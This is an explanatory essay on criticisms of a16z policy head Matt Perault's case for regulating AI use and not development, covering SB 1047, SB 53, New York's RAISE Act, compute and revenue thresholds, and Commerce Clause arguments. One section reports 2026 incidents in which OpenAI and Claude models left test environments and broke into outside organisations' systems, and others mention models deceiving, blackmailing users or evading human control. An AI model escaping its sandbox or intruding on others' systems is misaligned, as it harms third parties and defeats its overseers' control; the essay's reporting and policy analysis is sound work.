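# Criticisms of Matt Perault's AI policy positions and his replies

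## What Matt Perault argues and which laws he opposes

Matt Perault is the head of artificial intelligence policy at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm. He argues that governments should punish people and companies that use AI to do harm, and leave the development of AI models largely unregulated. Where models do need rules, he wants Congress to write them, not the states. a16z invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in how AI is regulated. Since 2025, California and New York have enacted laws of the kind he warns against. AI safety advocates, state legislators and legal scholars have attacked his position, though most address a16z or the general argument without naming Perault.

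Before joining a16z, Perault led global policy development at Facebook, where he worked on competition, law enforcement and human rights, and later ran the Center on Technology Policy at the University of North Carolina (UNC), according to the firm's biography of him. In mid-November 2024, ChainCatcher's *a16z appoints former Facebook policy director Matt Perault as head of AI* reported his move to the firm. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a 2026 conversation with his colleague Collin McCune, Perault credited the principle he defends, regulating AI's use and not its development, to McCune, the firm's founders and another colleague, who had settled on it before he arrived.

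Perault presents himself as a voice for "Little Tech". His firm's founders use that term for technology startups, as opposed to large incumbents, in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). Perault grants that the firm itself is not little. In *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation, With Matt Perault*, an interview recorded in June 2025 by ITIF, a Washington think tank, he said that few others speak up for small startups, many of which have no general counsel, let alone a head of policy. He also admitted he had so far worked most directly with the portfolio companies that have bigger teams, because the smallest ones struggle even to find someone to join a call.

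### The argument of January 2025

Two terms help here. Use-based regulation attaches to what people or companies do with AI, such as fraud or discrimination, whatever model they use. Development-stage rules put duties on those who build AI models, such as safety plans, testing or incident reports, and apply before anyone comes to harm. The case for use-based regulation that Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, made shortly after joining the firm rests on four premises:

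1. Technology law has governed uses, not construction. No single law regulates how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and has nothing to add about how to make hammers. Perault's internet example concerns the protocols underneath it: TCP/IP, which lets computers exchange data, HTTP for websites and SMTP for email. Lawmakers left these alone and regulated the browsers and websites that people deal with directly.

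2. Existing law already covers most harms that people do with AI. Statutes on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and unfair or deceptive trade practices contain no exception for AI, so prosecutors and regulators can use them now.

3. Duties on developers fall hardest on startups. A large company can put dozens of lawyers and engineers onto compliance. A startup that already struggles to pay for computing power and talent cannot, so fewer companies end up building models and consumers have less to choose from.

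4. Such duties do not themselves protect consumers. A compliance regime based on the mathematics inside a model does not change whether a criminal is liable for using AI to defraud someone or to share intimate images without consent.

If Perault is right that development-stage rules burden startups and do little for consumers, those rules do more harm than good, whether or not the analogies to hammers and protocols hold. But his argument depends heavily on how much existing law covers, because he relies on it to claim that little would go unpoliced if lawmakers left developers alone.

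He has put the argument less absolutely in conversation. In the ITIF interview, he called requirements on development a kind of tax that discourages beneficial work as well as harmful work. He allowed that making models harder to build could conceivably reduce harm, but objected that this was inefficient. Talking to McCune, he conceded that an impact assessment (a written review of a system's likely effects) might prevent fraud in some circumstances, but thought the chances small. So he is arguing that time and money spent on enforcement protect people more than the same time and money spent on paperwork.

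Eight days after the essay, Perault (2025) argued in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that any laws on the design, construction and performance of AI models should come from Congress, while states should enforce their own criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law against harmful conduct within their borders. He bases this division on Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. He later told McCune that a state fraud statute aimed specifically at AI would also be workable.

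### What he and the firm support

Perault says his alternative needs capable enforcers. The January essay calls for technical training for prosecutors and better information sharing between agencies, and in the ITIF interview he added staff and money to that list. He also accepts new legislation where existing law has gaps, provided that it addresses marginal risk (the risk AI adds to what already existed) and that its benefits exceed its costs, including any harm to competition.

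The firm has since turned this into a nine-part programme for Congress, published in its own name after California enacted the second of the laws described below. The programme, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, begins with punishing harmful uses. The Justice Department and other agencies would work out how current statutes apply to AI cases, identify gaps and recommend fixes, and Congress would give them the budget and expertise to bring those cases. Companies that know a user is a minor would have to offer parental controls and make clear that the system is not a human or a licensed professional. They would also need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Much of the rest is public investment in worker training, research and a national institute that would give startups and researchers access to computing power and data.

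The roadmap does place a duty on model developers. Under its fourth item, the developer of a base model (a general model on which others build products) would have to disclose "AI model facts", which the firm compares to a nutrition label. These would include the model's developer, release date, intended uses, types of input and output, supported languages, and terms of service or license, along with the period its training data covers. Less powerful models would be exempt, and no company would have to reveal trade secrets or its model's numerical parameters. The item would not require a safety plan, testing or incident reporting. A federal office, rather than the developer, might test models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to evade human control.

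The disclosure duty is small, but it is still a rule on development, because it binds those who build models and applies before anyone is harmed. The firm's slogan about use and development is therefore stricter than its programme. In practice, a16z and its opponents disagree about which duties developers should have, how large a developer must be before those duties apply, and who should impose them.

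### The laws in dispute

The dispute is mainly about three state measures. Each applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and identifies them by a threshold for computing power, training cost or revenue.

The first was California's SB 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The bill, the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered some modified versions of those models if the computing for the modification alone cost more than $10 million. Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical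 harm", roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state attorney general, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum civil penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model just over the cost threshold, that comes to about $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied to violations that caused death or other harm, according to the National Law Review.

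Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he warned of a "false sense of security" because the bill covered only large and expensive models. Perault had not yet joined a16z, so the firm's campaign against the bill is not part of his record. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers are warned that AI regulation could stifle innovation* called the firm a key force in the opposition. The same article reports that Perault, new in his post, told a conference of state officials in New Orleans that heavy burdens on model development slow innovation and competition. He also criticised Colorado's AI law there, saying its risk assessments keep startups out of the market.

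Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, the next year, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the training-cost test. It also adds a second tier for "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

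Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must summarise their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Only large frontier developers are liable for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The law omits SB 1047's shutdown capability, its mandatory audits and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. In its findings, the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but noted that their models might one day need further legislation.

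The short transparency report closely resembles the roadmap's model facts. Both include release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and conditions of use. Perault objects instead to the safety framework. When McCune told him in 2026 that Democrats in Congress wanted something like SB 53's framework in a federal law, Perault replied that "we would strongly oppose" this because it would put startups at a significant disadvantage and concentrate the market.

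New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, sponsored it. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered "large developers", defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Universities doing academic research were exempt. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer had to implement a written safety protocol, publish a redacted version, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk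 of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Bores had originally wanted to require outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

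In his ITIF interview that same month, Perault complained about state proposals that make a company determine whether its model "poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm". He didn't name a bill, but both RAISE and SB 1047 used that wording. He thought such determinations, and the compliance work that follows, were disproportionately hard on small companies.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE on 19 December 2025 with the computing-cost thresholds still in the text, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. But she signed on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026,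 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the 2025 wording with something close to SB 53. It adopts California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and its requirements for a published framework and a transparency report are much the same. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowers the maximum penalties, again only for large frontier developers, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. However, New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements by rule.

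Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with that office, naming their main owners, and pay a share of its running costs. Without a current statement they may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and each day without one can cost them $1,000. This requirement is the closest thing in the three measures, as they now stand, to what Perault calls licensing. He uses the word broadly, to cover any rule that a model must reach a set score on a government test before release, and even voluntary certification if the reward is protection from lawsuits. New York's office has no such test. Gounardes has since introduced another New York State Senate bill that would have outside verifiers check whether developers comply with their own frameworks.

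## Whether rules on the use of AI can replace rules on its development

Perault's alternative works mostly after someone has misused a model, when a prosecutor, a regulator or the injured party takes them to court. It is unclear how this would deal with a harm too large for any court to put right, or one that happens before a developer has released anything.

### Harm too large to punish afterwards

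Nathan Labenz put both problems to Perault in mid-2025 in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of Labenz's podcast, Cognitive Revolution. a16z had recently bought the podcast's network, but Labenz said he was under no pressure over the interview. He compared frontier AI research to work in laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to learn how to treat them. The researchers mean well, but laboratories have leaked before, and a developer could likewise lose control of a powerful model it never meant to release. Labenz took no view on where COVID came from, but he said that if a laboratory did start a pandemic that killed more than ten million people, a fine would hardly be enough.

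Perault said he knew little about how the law treats biological research, but thought the analogy was a good one based on his superficial understanding. He argued that society gives researchers wide latitude even when their work could be dangerous, because the same work may show how to stop the next virus, and that the law should punish release and misuse rather than the research itself. He cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal from his time at Facebook, in which an academic obtained user data within the company's terms and then misused it. Perault thought the initial transfer was probably desirable and only the misuse was wrong. He also asked how many constraints governments had put on biological research since COVID, and Labenz couldn't name any.

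None of this really answers the objection. A penalty for deliberate release does little to prevent accidental leaks. Fear of liability might make a laboratory more careful, but no company could pay for a pandemic, so the most it could lose is far less than the harm it could cause. If governments did nothing after COVID, that doesn't show they were right. Labenz said he would support a narrow ban on creating new viruses of extreme lethality or transmissibility, and he pointed out that laboratories already work under security levels that let them choose their own experiments.

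Perault was more persuasive about the remedy. He said that publishing a safety protocol does not make a product safe, and that such documents might prevent some incidents, but perhaps very few. Labenz largely agreed, and defended the bills as a way to avoid "flying blind" rather than as a strong barrier against disaster. If Perault is right, the risk of irreversible harm does not justify the particular laws he was opposing, but it doesn't follow that punishing misuse would be enough. Someone who shares both Labenz's worry and Perault's doubts about safety protocols could just as well conclude that developers need stricter rules.

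In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and his colleagues Jai Ramaswamy and Martin Casado also reply that lawmakers should concentrate on harmful uses until people better understand AI's marginal risks. That understanding requires evidence, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, call gathering it arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now. Waiting for better evidence is a weak reason to oppose rules that would produce it, unless the evidence can come from somewhere else. The federal testing office in a16z's roadmap might provide it.

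Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, doubts the danger itself. In the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, recorded after California enacted SB 53, he told Perault that AI was "light years away" from acting on its own because models could work for at most a few hours on very simple tasks. That assessment became outdated in 2026.

### Where development ends and use begins

Perault's distinction between AI development and use is clearest when a developer sells a model and a customer commits a crime with it, and other situations are harder to sort. Enforcement takes work even in the clear cases. Perault told Labenz that as a summer intern in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division he watched lawyers spend most of their time building cases, and he expects AI discrimination to be just as hard to spot.

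Rules on use can be harder to apply when a developer never releases its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. They accept that use-based regulation could reach some of the risks, because trading is a use whoever does it. Labenz was worried about a developer using such a model to design its successor. An Anthropic employee had said the company wanted its Claude models to take over machine-learning research so that the staff could go to the beach, and Labenz feared that laboratories would keep their most capable systems to themselves. Such research breaks no law and has no victim until something goes wrong, so a rule that punishes harmful use gives the authorities no reason to investigate before then.

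Open-weight models raise a different difficulty because their developers publish the numerical parameters. Anyone can download a model, change it and run it, and the developer can't recall it. In Perault's virus analogy, publication looks like release, the act he wants to punish. Yet the firm wants developers to be free to publish, and Appenzeller complained that fear of lawsuits already discourages American companies from doing so. They can avoid the contradiction by holding only those who misuse a downloaded model liable. As some evidence that this works, Appenzeller said that nearly every image-generation site filters its output because child sexual abuse imagery is illegal.

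But the filter belongs to the site, and someone running the model at home can leave it off. The only protection left is what the developer built into the model. In a16z's *Open Models Measurable Safeguards*, Perault interviewed staff of Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image models. According to a16z's introduction, changes the company made after initial training cut vulnerabilities in its latest models by up to 98%. The figure comes from the company's own evaluations, but it suggests that much of an open model's safety depends on choices made during development. Appenzeller replies that criminals can download Chinese or European models whatever American law requires. That is a good point about models with a foreign equivalent, but a weaker one about the most capable American models, which tend to be ahead of foreign ones.

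The hardest case for Perault is damage done during a test by an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three Claude models, one of them an internal research model, had entered the live systems of three outside organisations (Moyo, *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, 2026). These intrusions dated back to April, and a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

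No customer had misused anything in these incidents. A defender of use-based regulation could answer that the developers were the users, since they ran the tests, and that the victims could sue them for negligence. That is a fair answer on compensation, but hacking laws generally punish people who intend to break in, and these accounts describe no such intention at either company. A negligence claim would depend on what precautions a careful developer takes when testing a dangerous model, and development-stage rules try to settle that question before any damage occurs. The fixes also concern development. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) presents steps to strengthen the security, monitoring and alignment of its models.

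Perault could also cite the incidents in support of his position. SB 53 had been in force since January, and both companies are large enough that it requires them to publish a safety framework. The intrusions happened anyway, which fits his view that safety documents prevent little. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, drew a different lesson at an event the institute co-hosted that August (LawAI, 2026). Arnold, who was not addressing Perault, said that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient, and that governments needed mandatory incident reports, the ability to investigate serious cases and more visibility into models that companies use internally.

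### Regulating the company instead of the model or the user

Ball and Ramakrishnan think Perault's side and its opponents would both regulate the wrong thing. They argue that rules triggered by a model's properties go out of date quickly. SB 1047 used the computing power spent on training as a rough sign of danger, but OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics while almost certainly falling below the bill's threshold. Developers had found that models improve if they get more computing power while answering, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Training computation is also hard to count, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. Some dangers don't come from a model's properties, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm or an employee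 sabotaging safety systems.

They object that the most worrying traits, such as a tendency to deceive, would probably arise in training, where users can neither see nor correct them. Use-based regulation also wouldn't help if a model blackmailed the person using it, because it governs that person's conduct.

Use-based rules can also cover far more businesses than frontier rules, which would cover perhaps five to ten American firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems used in decisions that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined such decisions so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment before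 advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

This is a serious objection to use-based regulation in general, but it mostly does not apply to Perault's version, because he also opposes mandatory impact assessments. HB 1709 regulated uses of AI but imposed its duties in advance, whereas Perault wants penalties for people who break the law. His version is therefore cheaper for honest businesses, but it relies almost entirely on deterrence to prevent harm, and Labenz's objection applies to that reliance.

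Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, meaning rules aimed at large AI companies as organisations. Their sample wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. The companies' duties could range from disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear plants, and they do not choose between these. They expect courts to deal with companies that split themselves up to stay under the limit, as courts already do in banking and labour law. They admit they have no good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers. Still, a $1 billion limit would exempt almost every startup, so Perault's argument about compliance costs has little force against it. He would have to rely on his doubts about whether such duties work.

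Peter Salib defended the AI safety bills already proposed in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib 2025), a Lawfare article that the Institute for Law & AI republished in June 2025. He was answering three critics of such bills, including Ball but not Perault. Salib argued that SB 1047 and RAISE, as it then stood, required companies to make a plan and act reasonably, but let each company choose the safeguards that would least hamper its work. He also argued that complaints about vague terms, or about costs that weigh more on small firms, would count against practically any law.

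He overstates this for SB 1047, which did require specific measures, including the ability to shut a model down completely. The description fits RAISE better. Labenz similarly told Perault that companies under these bills would largely assess themselves. Perault replied that lawmakers should focus on harms, and then turned to which companies the bills would cover.

### The threshold dispute in numbers

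Supporters of RAISE thought its $100 million threshold for training costs would protect startups. Salib wrote that very few startups have nine-figure computing budgets, and that those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. In Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, an interview with the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, Labenz estimated that the bill would cover between a high single-digit and a low double-digit number of companies.

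Perault sees this small number as the problem. He told Labenz that a law designed for five or ten companies accepts a concentrated market and helps to create one, and he compared this to how governments once regulated telephone monopolies. Labenz replied that the cost of training already limits the frontier to a handful of firms, and that when he asks people to name the top developers, they list between three and ten. Perault agreed that computing power and data are natural barriers, but saw no reason for governments to add another.

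He also argued that the $100 million threshold would eventually cover startups. He said the bill did not limit that amount to one model or one year, so a company could reach it with "a large number of $25 million models", though four would be enough. Appenzeller said that some startups the firm knows had hit $100 million within their first 12 months. Many also build on open-source models whose training costs they cannot find out.

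Perault was right that the 2025 text of RAISE added costs together without a time limit. But it counted only spending on frontier models, so building cheaper, ordinary models would not have made a startup a "large developer". The point is now moot because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act instead use thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue.

Appenzeller calls any fixed computing threshold a "time bomb". By his figures, a widely used AI chip performs about four quadrillion operations a second, a thousand times more than chips did a decade ago. One such chip running at full speed would need almost 800 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If chips become a thousand times faster again, one would need less than ten months. So hobbyists won't reach the threshold for some years, but within a decade or so it could cover developers who are not at the frontier. A startup with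 modest revenue would then face the lighter duties of a frontier developer, though not the framework or the fines.

Perault prefers revenue as the measure. He says a company with substantial sales has a product on the market and money for lawyers, while a handful of engineers may have a large training budget. He regards such exemptions as second best, and agreed with readers who asked why lawmakers should exempt companies from bad policy when they could write good policy instead. Even so, the two states have adopted much of what he asked for.

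Perault's remaining complaint is about the $500 million revenue threshold. He and Appenzeller described a company with tens of employees that reached a $500 million annual run rate after about 15 months of sales, which they said would put it in the same category as Google. It would be in that category only if it had also trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A run rate also projects a year's revenue from recent sales, so the company may not yet have earned $500 million in any year. Appenzeller thought most companies can handle compliance at around that size, and Perault said it was fair to expect a company that large to hire a general counsel. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

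Revenue measures market success rather than danger, a drawback Perault does not address in his argument. A well-funded laboratory that uses its best model only internally may have no revenue, so a revenue test would miss it, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would catch it. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents regardless of revenue.

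### What developers should have to disclose

Perault accepts some compulsory transparency. The firm was already pitching its fact sheet for AI models to policymakers in April 2025, according to Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025). In *AI Model Facts*, Perault says any disclosure requirement must be constitutional, useful to the people who use the model, and cheap enough for startups. His list of facts to disclose is close to the one in the later roadmap, but adds the location of the developer's headquarters and, possibly, scores on well-established benchmarks. Developers would publish the sheet with each new model and update it if something important changed. Startups that adapt another company's model would be exempt, since they may not know how it was trained.

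Perault thinks that many broader mandates violate the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts most readily accept compulsory commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. He relies on two cases from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In NetChoice v. Bonta, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful material. It held that the First Amendment applies even to reports that only the government will see. In X Corp. v. Bonta, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report twice a year on how they moderate content, because the reports forced them to express views on contested subjects. Perault argues that making a developer speculate about future safety risks or bias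 does the same.

The argument is stronger against some disclosures than others. A model's release date and a break-in during a test are facts, while a forecast of catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion. A published safety framework lies somewhere in between. The appellate lawyers whom Perault interviewed for a16z's *AI and the First Amendment* were more cautious than he was in his essay. Paul Mezzina said that courts had blocked some of California's reporting laws and let others stand, and that the law was still developing. Allon Kedem said that the social media rules failed partly because there is no neutral way to define hate speech. A court might find it easier to define a test for whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

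Perault's critics want disclosure for a different purpose. LawAI grants that transparency laws can face First Amendment challenges, but says the public should have basic information about how developers build AI systems and what risks those systems pose. Labenz asked Perault whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should have to reveal what the models in their laboratories can do. Perault pointed to the fact sheet and its value to consumers. But consumers cannot choose a model that is not on sale, and developers would have to provide a fact sheet only when they release a model, so it would not cover the ones Labenz asked about. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that large developers report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency they find, including in models still in training.

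Perault would leave anything beyond the fact sheet to voluntary competition. He cites Anthropic's published safety policy as an example that others might copy or improve on. The 2026 disclosures offer him some support, since OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. But Anthropic found the April intrusions only after that announcement, about three months after they happened.

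## Whether states may regulate how AI models are built

Even if developers should have duties like these, the states may be the wrong governments to impose them. Perault makes two claims that people often confuse. He argues that the Constitution already bars some state AI laws, even though Congress has passed nothing to replace them, and that Congress should override, or preempt, such laws. Judges decide whether the first claim is right, but even if they find that states have the power to regulate developers, Congress can still take it away.

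### What the Constitution already forbids

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this power a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has not legislated. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, divide the doctrine into three rules. The first bars a state from discriminating against businesses from elsewhere, but few AI laws do that, so Perault and Ramaswamy rely on the other two. Under Pike balancing, named after a 1970 Supreme Court case, a court strikes down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. The rule against extraterritoriality bars a state from controlling commerce wholly outside its borders.

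The leading recent case concerns a California law that bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs that cannot lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around freely. Pork producers sued, arguing that most of the cost would fall on firms in other states because California imports almost all its pork, according to Justia's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court ruled against them. All nine justices rejected an "almost per se" ban on state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere, as NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) explains, but no majority opinion settled the Pike claim.

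Perault and Ramaswamy take some comfort from that split. They count six justices who wanted to keep Pike balancing and only three who would have abandoned it. They also write that Chief Justice Roberts and three colleagues would have invalidated the law, but that overstates the four justices' position. According to the Federalist Society, those four would have sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the producers had stated a Pike claim.

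Their best recent authority on extraterritoriality is *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit. They describe it as striking down a Minnesota law on insulin prices. The law actually prohibited certain price increases on generic drugs, and the court upheld a preliminary injunction, a temporary block that depends on who is likely to win, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025) reported. The trial court entered final judgment on the claim that November, after the two sides reached an agreement. The decision still matters, and the O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* calls it one of the first major appellate rulings on extraterritoriality since Ross. But it does not bind federal courts in California, New York or Colorado, which belong to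 other circuits.

The two cases are compatible. California regulated what shops inside California could sell, and farmers elsewhere changed their methods as a result. Minnesota regulated the price of drug sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside Minnesota because the drugs later reached people in the state. Much of the argument over state AI laws depends on whether a duty on an out-of-state developer is more like California's law or Minnesota's.

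### A Seattle model in New York

Perault and Ramaswamy were writing about the original text of New York's RAISE Act, which applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Suppose a developer in Seattle trains and releases a model, and a company it has never dealt with uses that model for a service in New York. If the developer is large enough for RAISE to cover, it must write and publish a safety protocol, even though everyone who trained and tested the model works in Washington State.

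The developer has a reasonable argument that the law is extraterritorial because, like the drug manufacturer, it did its business elsewhere and someone else carried the product into the state. New York's lawyers could reply that the law takes effect only because the model is running in New York, so the commerce is not wholly outside the state, and that after Ross an effect on distant producers is not enough to invalidate a law. They could add that a duty to publish a protocol does not set the terms of any sale in Seattle. That reply would have been weaker for the ban, since removed by the legislature, on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Perault and Ramaswamy warned that a lawsuit in New York could use the ban to keep an open-source model from everyone, not just New Yorkers. If the developer sells access directly to New Yorkers, it is doing business in the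 state and most of the extraterritoriality objection no longer applies.

Under Pike balancing, courts weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. The pork producers in Ross could convert all their farms, set some aside for California, or stop selling there, and they could pass some of the cost on to customers. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the Seattle developer has none of these choices. They say it cannot write a protocol for New York alone, because it trains and tests one model for everyone. It cannot easily leave New York, because users can get around a ban on using the model there. And many AI products are free, so there is no price to raise. They recognize that a judge might treat free access as a business preference, which Ross does not protect. They reply that New York could then end free AI for the whole country. That would follow only if compliance cost enough to make free products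 unprofitable, and they don't estimate the cost.

On benefits, they argue that a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still offer a harmful product. They add that a duty to study rare catastrophes might draw a small team away from routine safety problems that affect more people. The second worry is reasonable, but RAISE did not apply to small teams below its spending threshold. Their claim that "every open source AI model developer would be compelled to comply" is wrong about RAISE for the same reason.

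The Pike argument has weakened since New York rewrote the act to follow California's SB 53 closely. A developer that already complies with SB 53 would mainly have to report incidents faster, provide the disclosure statement and pay a share of the new office's costs. If a court counts only these additions, the burden is small.

Other lawyers dispute the premise that a state's rules have effects beyond its borders. The 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* responds to President Trump's executive order on state AI laws rather than to Perault, but the order relied on a similar theory. In American Libraries Association v. Pataki, an early internet case, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material because websites could not tell New Yorkers from anyone else. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law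 that makes some pornography sites check visitors' ages, and noted how much the internet had changed. The essay concludes that companies can now locate users, verify identities and switch features off state by state, so one state's law need not determine how a product works nationwide.

The Texas case was about free speech, so the essay has to extend the case's reasoning to commerce. The extension is convincing for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can show New Yorkers a different warning or withhold a feature from them. It is less convincing for a duty to test a model before release, since location software cannot divide a training run by state. Open-source models are even harder to adapt to each state's rules. Perault and Ramaswamy had already made the sound practical point that a developer has no control over where people use a model once it is published.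 They also say that open source is more than a "favored" business method because the last two administrations supported it, but presidential support doesn't create a constitutional right.

Their constitutional argument therefore best fits a developer that publishes its model openly, does no business in the regulating state, and is still large enough for the law to cover, which describes very few startups.

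### The evidence problem and the Colorado suit

In September 2025 Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that many state laws impose costs that "far outweigh local benefits". Seven months later, *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) conceded that judges almost never have the data to make that comparison well. They point out that the Supreme Court in Pike called the state's interest "minimal" without explaining how it had measured anything. The phrase "clearly excessive" also has no agreed meaning. A law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, and nobody knows whether $3 or $4 would be too much. They expect courts to uphold some costly laws and strike down some useful ones.

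They propose that legislators attach to every AI bill a statement that estimates its costs and benefits and explains why they rejected milder options. An independent office would compare those estimates with results every six to twelve months. Companies could report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department, and the White House office that reviews federal regulations would analyse burdensome state laws.

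These are sensible proposals, and they would help defenders of good laws as much as challengers of bad ones. But they make the earlier essay's confident claims harder to defend, because its figures concerned other kinds of law. A study of Europe's privacy law found that profits fell 12% at small companies and less than 5% at large ones, and a California committee warned that AB 1018, a bill on discriminatory AI decisions, might cost local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Neither figure measures what a safety protocol costs a frontier developer. A challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive, so for now the lack of data favours the states.

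On 9 April 2026, five days before the second essay, xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act. The suit seemed likely to become a test case. The act required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to disclose how they did so. Systems counted as high-risk if they substantially influenced decisions about things like jobs, loans or medical care. Each violation could cost $20,000.

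xAI brought both of the claims that Perault and Ramaswamy had described. For extraterritoriality, it imagined a healthcare company with no offices in Colorado that uses Grok, and a Colorado resident who visits one of its clinics in another state. A single medical decision there could make xAI liable under Colorado law. This is a better example than the Seattle one, because nothing in it happens in Colorado. Its weakness is that the act covered only developers "doing business in this state", so xAI could not present itself as a stranger to Colorado. Perault and Ramaswamy had left out that limit when they criticised the act for reaching beyond the state.

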